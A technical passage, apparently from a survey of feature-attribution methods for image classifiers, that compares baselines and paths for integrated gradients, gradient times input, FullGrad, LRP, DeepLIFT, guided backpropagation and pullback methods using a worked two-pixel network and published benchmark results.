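| Blurred (1.5, 1.5) | What did the local detail add? | 10.5 | (−4, 0.5) |
| One noise image (2, 1) | How does the image differ from one arbitrary picture? | 12 | (−7, 2) |
| Maximum distance (3, 0) | How does the image differ from the picture least like it? | 15 | (−13, 5) |
| Two training images, (0, 2) and (1, 0), averaged | How does the image differ from typical data? | 1 (average) | (4, 2) |

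The first pixel's derivative is never negative in this network, so its attribution is positive if the baseline is darker than the image at that pixel and negative if the baseline is brighter. A reader who sees −4 on a map without knowing the baseline could easily conclude, wrongly, that brightening the pixel lowers the class score.

Each alternative baseline has a weakness. The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its original value, so no pixel can match it. But Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy represents missing detail better, but blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the map favours edges and texture. Random noise favours no colour, but in a single noise image some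 pixels will fall near their true values by chance and appear dark on the map whether or not they matter to the classifier.

The best baseline also depends on the images. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) compared maps with the regions that people had marked as relevant. Their measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for random attributions and 1 if every marked pixel ranks above every unmarked one. For integrated gradients on ImageNet photographs, it was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with the average of black and white, and 0.689 with the average of two random images. On retinal scans the order was reversed, and the same baselines scored 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791. One possible reason is that retinal scans have a black surround, and a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution.

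### Averaging over many baselines

A single baseline can be replaced by a probability distribution p over baselines. The attribution is then the average over all of them:

A_i(x) = ∫ IG_i(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

Expected Gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, uses the training data as the distribution. Computing a full integral for every training image would be slow, so the method treats the baseline and the position on the line as two random draws:

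EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x_i′) · ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))]

The program draws a training image x′ and a number α between 0 and 1, uses α to blend x′ with the input image x, computes the gradient at the blend, and multiplies the gradient by x − x′. It repeats this and averages the results. Each repetition takes one backward pass.

Erion and colleagues needed a method that worked with few samples because they wanted to use attributions during training, for example to penalise networks whose maps were too rough. One sample per training image was enough, since the errors averaged out over many images. A map of one photograph needs far more, and Sturmfels and colleagues found that Expected Gradients needed more samples than integrated gradients to converge.

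Averaging over baselines keeps a form of completeness, in that the attributions add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues write this as Σ_i A_i(x) = S(x) − E[S(x′)]. The last row of the table is an example. The baseline (0, 2) alone gives (8, 0) and (1, 0) alone gives (0, 4), so each gives one pixel zero attribution. Their average, (4, 2), gives both pixels a nonzero attribution, and its sum of 6 is the score of 7 minus the average baseline score of 1.

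Averaging attributions over several baselines can still leave a blind spot. In a linear model, the average attribution is w_i · (x_i − E[x_i′]), the same as integrated gradients would give with the average baseline, so a pixel that matches the average gets zero attribution. Averaging over black and white baselines, a remedy that Lundstrom and colleagues trace to a TensorFlow tutorial, therefore gives mid-grey pixels zero attribution in a linear classifier. Deep networks are not linear, so the attributions from different baselines usually do not cancel completely.

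Gaussian noise centred on the photograph is the extreme case, because the average baseline is then the photograph, so every attribution in a linear model would be zero. In the two-pixel network with σ = 1, the attributions add up to 0.12, which is the score of 7 minus the blurred score of 6.88 from the section on SmoothGrad. Sturmfels and colleagues clip the noise to the valid brightness range, which moves the average baseline away from the photograph, especially for very dark and very bright pixels.

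The experimental support for Expected Gradients is modest. Erion and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic, non-image data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored higher on 17, usually by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667. Their significance test treats the measures as independent, although all 18 are variations on keeping or removing features.

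Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how far the logit fell. The training-set and uniform-noise baselines did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline has an advantage when it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. They did not name a best baseline.

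*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that Expected Gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is plausible, since a random training photograph differs from the image at almost every pixel, including those in the background. But "irrelevant" is a human judgement, and a map that highlights the background would be correct for the network that recognised wolves by the snow.

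*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes its baselines from the path between the original baseline and the photograph instead of using other images. If they are spread evenly along a straight line, the derivative at point α receives a weight of α, because only the baselines before that point have paths that pass through it. The derivatives near the photograph, where a saturated score is flat, therefore count the most. For the saturating function f at x = 2, with an original baseline of 0, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25. The method makes the map less dependent on one baseline but brings back part of the saturation problem.

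### The same ends, a different route

The path affects the attributions even when both endpoints are fixed. In the earlier comparison of routes from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the attributions to x1 and x2 summed to 7 points on every route, but they were (3, 4) when x1 changed first and (8, −1) when x2 changed first.

The difference comes from the ReLUs. If the first pixel changes while the second is still black, the first unit stays off until x1 reaches 0.5, and the slope is 6 after that, so the first pixel gets 3 points. If the second pixel is already at 2, both units are on throughout and the slope is 8, so the first pixel gets 8 points. A pixel's credit therefore depends on the values of the other pixels when it changes.

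Researchers have used this freedom mainly to make maps less noisy. Their methods differ in what they blame for the noise.

### Blur Integrated Gradients

In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) attribute misleading marks on saliency maps to structures that the path creates. A blend of a photograph and random noise contains spots and edges that are not in the photograph. If the network responds to them, the map may mark features that the photograph does not have. Xu and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their maps, which uses a random baseline and marks areas outside a starfish.

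Their method, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. If L(α) is the photograph with a blur of strength α, the attribution is

BlurIG_i(x) = ∫ ∂S/∂x_i (L(α)) · ∂L_i/∂α dα, with α running from the strongest blur down to 0.

The use of Gaussian blur comes from scale-space theory, a branch of image processing. In this theory, more blur must never make a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker, so that blurring only destroys structure. The Gaussian is the only filter that meets this requirement and treats all directions and scales alike. A path from a black baseline fails the requirement mildly, because dimming a photograph makes dark spots darker, though it creates no new ones.

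In practice, the most blurred image serves as the baseline, and the user must choose how blurred it is, although Xu and colleagues say that the method needs no baseline. In a two-pixel picture, blurring moves both pixels towards their average along a straight line, so the method gives (−4, 0.5), as in the table.

At each step of the blur method, a pixel changes in proportion to how much it differs from its surroundings, so uniform areas hardly change and receive little credit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the method towards shape. For a photograph of a baboon, the blur method marked the outline of the head and limbs, while integrated gradients with a grey version of the photograph as its baseline marked the pink face and bottom.

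The method does not preserve symmetry. Two pixels that the network treats alike and that have equal values at both ends of the path will change at different rates along it if their surroundings differ. Xu and colleagues argue that the axiom makes little sense for images because it ignores where the pixels are. The method also does not satisfy non-decreasing positivity, because a pixel's value can both rise and fall along a blur path. For example, a grey pixel beside a bright patch can brighten under moderate blur and turn grey again under heavy blur. Xu and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and affine scale invariance, but Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in this claim as in the original argument for integrated gradients.

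To test whether blurred images are more natural to a network than blends with noise, Xu and colleagues took 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 classes. For each photograph, they recorded the last wrong class the network predicted before it settled on the right one, and counted the steps between the two classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree. The average distance was 8.59 for the blur path and 9.17 for a straight line from random noise. This measure compares meanings rather than appearances, which can give odd results. For lemons, the most common wrong class was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the straight one, and jackfruit is closer to lemon in WordNet even though a ping-pong ball looks more like one.

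Another example is more informative about faithfulness. The network had correctly classified a container as "eggnog", and only the blur map marked the packaging label. Xu and colleagues then found that the network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label did affect the classification.

The path also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises an object. Most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge accumulated as the blur decreased from σ = 6 to σ = 3, while most of the attribution for a Maltese dog accumulated below σ = 3. This makes sense if the network needs fine detail to tell one breed from another.

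### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that irrelevant pixels accumulate credit because gradients along the straight line are steep. Almost every point on the line is close to images with much higher and much lower scores, so the gradient is large in directions that have little to do with the path. They measured a gradient roughly ten times as large as the slope along the path. Gradients at successive points tend to resemble each other, so these sideways components don't fully cancel out over the whole line.

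Their method chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, find those with the smallest absolute derivatives. In practice this is the lowest 10%.
3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the photograph.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until the photograph is complete.

A pixel with a large derivative moves later, when its derivative may be smaller. Each step depends on the previous one, so a computer has to process the steps for one image in sequence, whereas it can process those of integrated gradients in parallel.

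The path can stray far from the straight line and pass through very unusual images. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues propose dividing the line into segments and applying the method to each one separately. The path then has to return to the line at fixed points, which they call anchors.

In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, both derivatives have the same size at first, so the path changes both pixels. At (0.25, 0.5) the gradient becomes (8, 1), and the path brings the second pixel to its final value before the first. The attributions are still (6.5, 0.5), because the gradient is (8, 1) along the rest of both this path and the straight one. A detour from the straight path changes the map only if it passes through regions with different gradients.

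Kapishnikov and colleagues show that the method keeps completeness, both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance and symmetry. They leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study, but a small example shows that it fails. For the score x1·x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1), the two derivatives stay equal, so both inputs move together and each gets 0.5. For the score 5·x1, the attributions are (5, 0) on any path. Linearity would require (5.5, 0.5) for the sum of the two scores, but the method gives (6, 0). The derivative of the sum with respect to x1 is always the larger, so x2 moves first, while x1 is still zero, and gets 0. The method also loses affine scale invariance, because it ranks derivatives, which depend on the units used for each pixel.

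Kapishnikov and colleagues began with a test that needs no human annotations. They built random closed paths from an image through two other points and back, and added up each pixel's attributions over the three segments. They argued that each pixel's total should be zero. The squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller with their method than with integrated gradients, depending on the network. But the test favours their method, which chooses its path to keep attributions small, because smaller attributions tend to leave smaller errors.

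They also compared the maps with human annotations, using the AUC as before:

| Method, black baseline where needed | ImageNet | Open Images | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
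| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Without anchors, the guided method was the best of these on photographs and the worst on retinal scans, where even an edge detector that doesn't use the network did better. The edge detector also beat integrated gradients on Open Images, another collection of photographs. Outlining objects is enough to score fairly well on this measure, which is a reason to distrust it as evidence about faithfulness.

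### Coarse structure first

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, blame the straight line for introducing fine detail too early. Like the blur method, theirs adds broad structure first, but it starts from a black image. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns:

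x − x′ = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each pattern is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, and σ_k is its strength. The path fades the patterns in, strongest first, and a setting controls how much the fade-ins overlap. If they overlap completely, the path is the straight line.

For an image of two rows, (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a black baseline, the decomposition has a uniform pattern with 1.5 in every pixel and a weaker checkerboard pattern that adds or subtracts 0.5. At the overlap that Kim and colleagues use, all four pixels first rise to 1.5, and then two continue to 2 while the others fall back to 1. Because pixel values can rise and then fall, the method lacks non-decreasing positivity, as the blur method does. Kim and colleagues write that it keeps all of integrated gradients' axiomatic guarantees, but the symmetry they prove concerns rotating or mirroring the whole image. Two interchangeable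 pixels with equal values can still change differently along the path and receive different credit.

They tested ten methods on three image collections and three networks, with 200 steps for most of the path methods. The main measure was the insertion-and-removal score described earlier, for which higher is better. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
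| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral method scored best in seven of the nine combinations of image set and network. With ResNet18, the blur method scored best on photographs of pets, and a method that searches for paths with concentrated attributions scored best on flowers. The spectral method took 1.21 seconds per map, compared with 1.05 for integrated gradients. It also did best in a test that retrains the network after removing pixels. On average, the brightest point in its maps fell on the object 66.9% of the time, slightly more often than the blur method's 64.8%.

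These results are good evidence for adding coarse structure first, at least for photographs. In a small trial on text, the method came close to integrated gradients only when the overlap was large enough to make the path nearly straight. Kim and colleagues also note that their mathematical argument for the order of the patterns does not prove that the maps are faithful.

The guided method scored below integrated gradients in three of the nine combinations, although it had won nearly every comparison in its own paper. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) likewise found that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another, and that different measures seem to capture different properties of a map. Sarpong and Commey recommend that papers always report the baseline and the path. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether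 two maps differ in what they show about the network or only in what the photograph was compared with.

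## Multiplying by the input and changing the backward pass

Integrated gradients needs many backward passes per map, and several faster methods are meant to compute contributions with only one. Some multiply the finished gradient by the image, and others change how the signal is passed back through a ReLU.

### Gradient times input

The simplest of these methods multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value:

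A_i(x) = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

Multiplying the gradient by the input began in 2016 as a way to make maps sharper, according to Ancona and colleagues. In a linear model, it also gives each input's contribution to the output compared with setting that input to zero, as in the example of the two investments.

For the two-pixel network at (1, 2), the gradient is (8, 1) and its elementwise product with the input is (8, 2). These attributions add up to 10, but the score is 7. Near this image the score is 8x1 + x2 − 3, and the product leaves out the constant. The −3 is the first hidden unit's bias of −1 multiplied by its output weight of 3.

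If we delete that bias, the score at (1, 2) rises to 10 and the product is complete. The same holds for any ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the image by a positive number k multiplies every layer's output by k, so S(kx) = k·S(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k, and then setting k to 1, gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂S/∂x_i = S(x)

Dimming the image also leaves every gate unchanged, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the image. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over this line, and that average equals the gradient at the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals the gradient times the input for such networks. If the score grows with the k-th power of brightness, the product must be divided by k to match integrated gradients.

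Hesse and colleagues suggest building networks without biases, so that a single backward pass gives attributions that satisfy the axioms of integrated gradients. They call the loss of accuracy "surprisingly minor". The speed matters most to people who use attributions during training, and they cite a case in which integrated gradients made training thirty times slower. The score of a network without biases also cannot saturate as the input is scaled from zero up to the image, because it changes linearly.

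Most existing networks have biases. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) tested how much the biases matter by setting them to zero in over 20 ImageNet classifiers. Only one of the networks without batch normalisation lost more than 1% of its accuracy, but those with batch normalisation stopped working. After retraining without biases, VGG-16 recovered fully and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of its performance. In an unmodified ResNet-50, the product of input and gradient still sums to much less or much more than the logit.

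### A separate share for the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep the biases and give them attributions of their own. For a ReLU network,

S(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂S/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂S/∂b_j

where the second sum runs over all the biases. In the two-pixel network, the derivative with respect to the first unit's bias is 3, so the bias gets −3, and 8 + 2 − 3 = 7. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked this identity numerically and found it exact up to rounding. The running averages in batch normalisation count as biases too, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that they are often much larger than the ordinary ones.

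They went beyond pixels because a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, one number more than a map of D pixels can hold. They proved that no map of pixels alone can be complete and also depend only on the linear formula that applies around the image. Integrated gradients is complete but lacks the second property. For example, the images (0.5, 1) and (1, 2) lie in the same region of the two-pixel network, so they share a linear formula and a gradient, but their attributions are (2.5, −0.5) and (6.5, 0.5). The second pixel counts as evidence against the class in the first image and as evidence for it in the second.

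Credits that sum exactly to the output do not always explain much. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the method assigns a credit of 1 to the outer constant and 0 to the input. The total is correct, but the constant is the same for every input, so it does not explain why this one scored 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret turn these numbers into a heatmap, called FullGrad, using the layout of convolutional networks. A filter's bias acts at every position in its layer, so its attributions form a small picture. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each picture to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and adds it to the map of gradient times input. After these steps the exact sum no longer holds, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge. When they blacked out the least important pixels of ImageNet photographs, the output changed less if the pixels were chosen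 by FullGrad than by any of the four methods they compared it with. They also suggest choosing the processing steps to suit the test. In a task where the sign mattered, turning an 8 into a 3 by removing pixels, the map worked better without absolute values.

Grabska-Barwińska doubts that FullGrad's advantage comes from the biases. She got better maps by replacing them with the activations of the hidden units, each multiplied by its own derivative. Retraining ResNet-50 without biases made the attributions complete but hardly improved the best maps, so she concluded that a readable explanation doesn't need completeness. FullGrad's advantage may come from using information from the hidden layers, whether or not that information includes the biases.

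### The image in the map

Multiplying the gradient by the image adds the image's own structure to the map. If two neighbouring pixels have the same derivative, 0.5, but brightness values of 0.1 and 0.9, the gradient map is flat there, while the product map shows an edge, with values of 0.05 and 0.45. This edge comes from the photograph, and the classifier may not use it. Ancona and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the method's sharpness comes from the photograph itself.

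The product is also zero wherever the pixel is zero, so black objects disappear from the map, as they do with a black baseline. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, average-coloured pixels become zero and disappear instead.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, based a general objection on this dependence on zero. They took a classifier of handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 to 1 and made a second version for pixels running from −1 to 0, with the same weights but with first-layer biases that cancelled the shift. Both networks gave the same output and the same gradient for every digit, but gradient times input gave different maps.

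The change can be large, as in the two-pixel network. Subtracting 1 from both pixels turns the image into (0, 1), and the first unit's bias has to change from −1 to 2 to compensate. The score is still 7 and the gradient is still (8, 1), but the product changes from (8, 2) to (0, 1), so the first pixel goes from having most of the credit to having none.

Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard to every digit, again with biases that cancelled it, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. Integrated gradients had the same problem with every baseline they tried in that test, including black. This objection to integrated gradients is weaker than it looks, because if the baseline is transformed in the same way as the digit, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the map. The problem comes from keeping the baseline fixed when the meaning of the pixel values changes.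 Gradient times input cannot avoid this problem, because its baseline is always zero.

### Changing the chain rule

The derivative is a sum over paths, as in the account of shattered gradients, and each path contributes the product of its weights and of its activation functions' slopes. Ancona and colleagues noticed that several methods keep this sum and replace only the slopes. If f is the activation function and z its input, the slope f′(z) gives way to some other number g(z):

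∂^g S/∂x_i = Σ_paths (product of weights) · (product of g(z))

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, does not look like a derivative at first. It starts with the score itself and hands it back from layer to layer. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what they added to its weighted sum. Under the version called ε-LRP, input i receives

r_i = Σ_j (w_ji · x_i / z_j) · r_j

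where z_j is the weighted sum of unit j, including its bias, and w_ji is the weight from i to j. A tiny number ε added to the denominator prevents division by zero. In the two-pixel network:

1. The logit of 7 is made up of 3·3 = 9 from the first unit and −2·1 = −2 from the second, so the units receive 9 and −2.
2. The first unit's sum of 3 is made up of 2 from each pixel and −1 from the bias. Its 9 points split into 6, 6 and −3.
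3. The second unit's sum of 1 is made up of −1 and 2. Its −2 points split into 2 and −4.

The pixels get 6 + 2 = 8 and 6 − 4 = 2, the same values as gradient times input, and the bias gets the remaining −3.

This is no accident. Suppose that the relevance of every unit in some layer equals its output times a factor m, so that r_j = f(z_j)·m_j. That is true of the logit, with m = 1. Putting it into the rule gives

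r_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ji · (f(z_j)/z_j) · m_j

The sum is the chain rule with g(z) = f(z)/z in place of the slope of f, so the same form holds at each layer down to the pixels. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the slope. In a network whose only nonlinear activations are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore gradient times input.

With other activations, the slope and the ratio of output to input differ. Tanh flattens out for large inputs. At z = 2 its slope is only 0.07, but the ratio is 0.48, which is the average slope between 0 and 2, so LRP can still pass credit through a saturated unit. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so its ratio becomes huge for inputs near zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, although the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful maps with sigmoids, and they suspect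 that such huge ratios concentrate the attributions on a few pixels.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also runs the network on a baseline image and records z̄, the input that each activation receives there. Its Rescale rule uses the average slope between the two states:

g(z) = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

DeepLIFT's final step multiplies by x − x′ instead of x. If the network has no biases, f(0) = 0 and the baseline is zero, then every z̄ is zero and DeepLIFT is the same as ε-LRP.

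In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, the first unit's input goes from −1 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, a ratio of 0.75. The second unit's input and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. The signals below the ReLUs are then 3·0.75 = 2.25 and −2·1 = −2:

- first pixel: 1 · (2·2.25 + (−1)·(−2)) = 6.5
- second pixel: 2 · (1·2.25 + 1·(−2)) = 0.5

Integrated gradients gave the same result. A first-layer unit's input changes at a constant rate along the straight line from the baseline to the image, so the fraction of the line on which the unit is on equals DeepLIFT's ratio. The first unit was on for the last three quarters of the line.

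This can fail with a second layer of ReLUs. For the earlier example ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gave (1.5, −0.5), but DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). The outer ReLU receives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image. DeepLIFT uses only these two values, so it treats the ReLU as fully on. In between, the ReLU's input drops below zero, and the ReLU is off for the first half of the line from the baseline to the image.

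Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT nevertheless closely approximated integrated gradients on most of their tasks, with far less computation. The exception was a recurrent network for text that multiplies the outputs of units together, on which DeepLIFT lost completeness. Where it works, DeepLIFT is also easy to implement, because deep-learning libraries let a programmer override the derivative of an activation function in a few lines.

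### Blocking negative signals

Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which came a year later, make a cruder change to the backward pass. The plain gradient blocks the backward signal at a ReLU that was off in the forward pass. DeconvNet ignores the forward pass and blocks the signal if it is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the reason for keeping only positive signals is that, coming from higher layers, they identify the pixels with a beneficial effect on the unit of interest.

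| Rule | Signal passes if | Two-pixel network at (1, 2) | At (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the ReLU's input is positive | (8, 1) | (2, −2) |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (6, 3) | (0, 0) |

At (1, 2), the signals arriving at the hidden units in the backward pass are 3 and −2. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation drop the −2, which removes the second unit's contribution. They therefore give 3 for the second pixel, where the true slope is 1, so the result is no longer a derivative of the score.

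At (0, 0.5), only the second unit is on, and brightening the second pixel lowers the score. DeconvNet still gives (6, 3). In this network, it does so for every image because its backward pass does not depend on the pixels.

### Recovering the picture

Guided backpropagation draws crisp outlines of the objects in a photograph, and they look like excellent explanations. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the outlines can appear without any learning. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. For a single patch y of the image, the backward pass adds up the filters:

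Σ_i h(V_i) · w_i · 1[w_i·y > 0]

Here w_i is a filter, V_i is the weight from its output to the logit, and the last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. Filters that respond to a patch resemble it slightly more than random filters do, so their average points in the direction of the patch. For guided backpropagation, h(V) is the positive part of V, so every filter left in the sum has a positive weight and the sum approaches a copy of the patch. For the plain gradient, h(V) is V, which is negative as often as positive, and the sum is noise.

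The class affects this formula only through the weights V_i. Once the negative weights are removed, the average weight is much the same for every class, so the map is too. DeconvNet lacks the formula's last factor and produces noise in this simple network, but max-pooling largely restores that factor because it tends to select filters that respond.

Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat. In a random network where each hidden unit was connected to the whole image, it did worse with 70,000 units than with 64 convolutional filters. Small filters matter because each covers only a few pixels, and few random filters are needed to reconstruct so small a patch.

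A trained network recovers only part of the picture. Its early filters respond mostly to edges, so outlines remain and smooth areas drop out. The theory is less rigorous for trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that different units in a later layer of VGG-16 produce nearly the same picture when traced back to the input, because the histograms of their weights look alike, but two units can have identical histograms and use different features. Their experiments are more convincing. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more with the plain gradient than with guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Randomizing the weights of the final dense layers also left the guided backpropagation map almost unchanged.

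In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network called it a "busby", a fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided map hardly changed. This is weaker evidence for the gradient map than it seems, because gradients can change between two images that look identical even if the classification stays the same.

### Losing the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a related failure in many versions of LRP. The rule they analysed in most detail, called z⁺ or α1β0, passes relevance only along positive contributions. In the two-pixel network, the second hidden unit counts against the class, so the first gets all 7 points and splits them equally between the pixels, giving (3.5, 3.5).

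Each layer of this backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose a layer has two units, and it keeps three quarters of each unit's relevance in place and sends a quarter to the other. If the explanation for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the one for "dog" as (0, 1), one layer turns them into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). After four such layers they are (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). After enough layers, the choice of class affects only the overall scale, which disappears when the software normalises the map.

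To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues placed two random vectors at a late layer, propagated both back by the method's own rule, and computed the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. They used 200 images and five random draws for each. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors are identical up to scale. In the toy example, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.6 after one layer and 0.99 after four. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly every modified rule they tested reached at least 0.99, including guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. The z⁺ rule came within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network. As a result, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

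Two methods, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, did not converge. In these networks, ε-LRP is the same as gradient times input and keeps its negative weights. DeepLIFT's rule for linear layers mixes positive and negative relevance, so the matrices do not all push the result in one direction. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

The criticism therefore depends on the LRP rule, and practitioners often combine several rules. A common combination applies ε-LRP to the final dense layers and a rule close to z⁺ to the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that the dense layers could then make whole areas of the VGG-16 map brighter or darker but could not change the details within them. They add that this may be harmless in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be all a doctor needs.

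Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended LRP, which several of them had helped to create. They object to judging a method by whether randomising the later layers changes its maps (a test discussed in a later section). If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Noisy maps pass the test easily because two noise patterns do not resemble each other. In their own test, which replaced patches of the photograph with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the output much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

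These are good reasons to expect some similarity between maps, but they don't explain why the maps for the cat and the dog look alike when the same trained network can distinguish the two animals. The patch test may also miss this failure. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that always outlines that object will do well whichever class it is supposed to explain.

### Softening the gates

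*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) proposes a change to the backward pass that does not block negative signals. It treats a network as applying a matrix W(x) to each image x, apart from the biases. The row of W(x) for a class then acts like the weights in a linear classifier, and the paper calls this row the pullback. In a ReLU network, the pullback equals the gradient. With smooth activations or attention layers, the two differ because the gradient also includes each pixel's effect on W(x). For an activation function f, leaving out that effect means replacing the slope with f(z)/z in the backward pass, the same ratio as in ε-LRP.

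For ReLU networks, the soft pullback also replaces each open or closed gate in the backward pass with Φ(z/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets the softness. It softens max-pooling in a similar way, so that values close to the largest also receive some of the signal. The forward pass, and so the classification, stays the same. With the published setting of τ = 0.6, the gates of the two-pixel network at (1, 2) become 1.00 and 0.95, and the map is (7.90, 1.10). SmoothGrad also replaced the gates with probabilities in this network, but on a photograph it needs dozens of passes to estimate them, while the soft pullback needs one.

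Another version, PullbackAscent, takes five steps from the image in the direction of the soft pullback, recomputing the pullback after each step, and uses the total change to the image as the map. Satkiewicz and colleagues took ten steps towards "ostrich" from unrelated photographs, and necks, eyes and beaks appeared in the images. Steps along the plain gradient usually produced something closer to noise.

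They tested four pairs of methods, one in each pair using the gradient and the other the pullback, on 1,000 ImageNet images with three networks and five measures. The pullback was better in 46 of the 60 comparisons, worse in seven and inconclusive in seven. The transformer is the cleaner test of the basic idea, because they did not soften its gates. The pullback was better in 13 of 20 comparisons on the transformer and in 33 of 40 on the two ReLU networks.

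| ResNet50 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Correlation with the map for a random class (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, five steps | 29.5 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| PullbackAscent | 5.4 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Infidelity is the squared error when the map is used to predict how the score responds to replacing square patches of the image. The exact gradient was unlikely to do well on this measure because it describes much smaller changes. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also scored badly, at 66.8 and 73.2. However, the measure multiplies the map by the change in each pixel, and both methods have already multiplied by a difference in pixel values, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they divide credit among the pixels.

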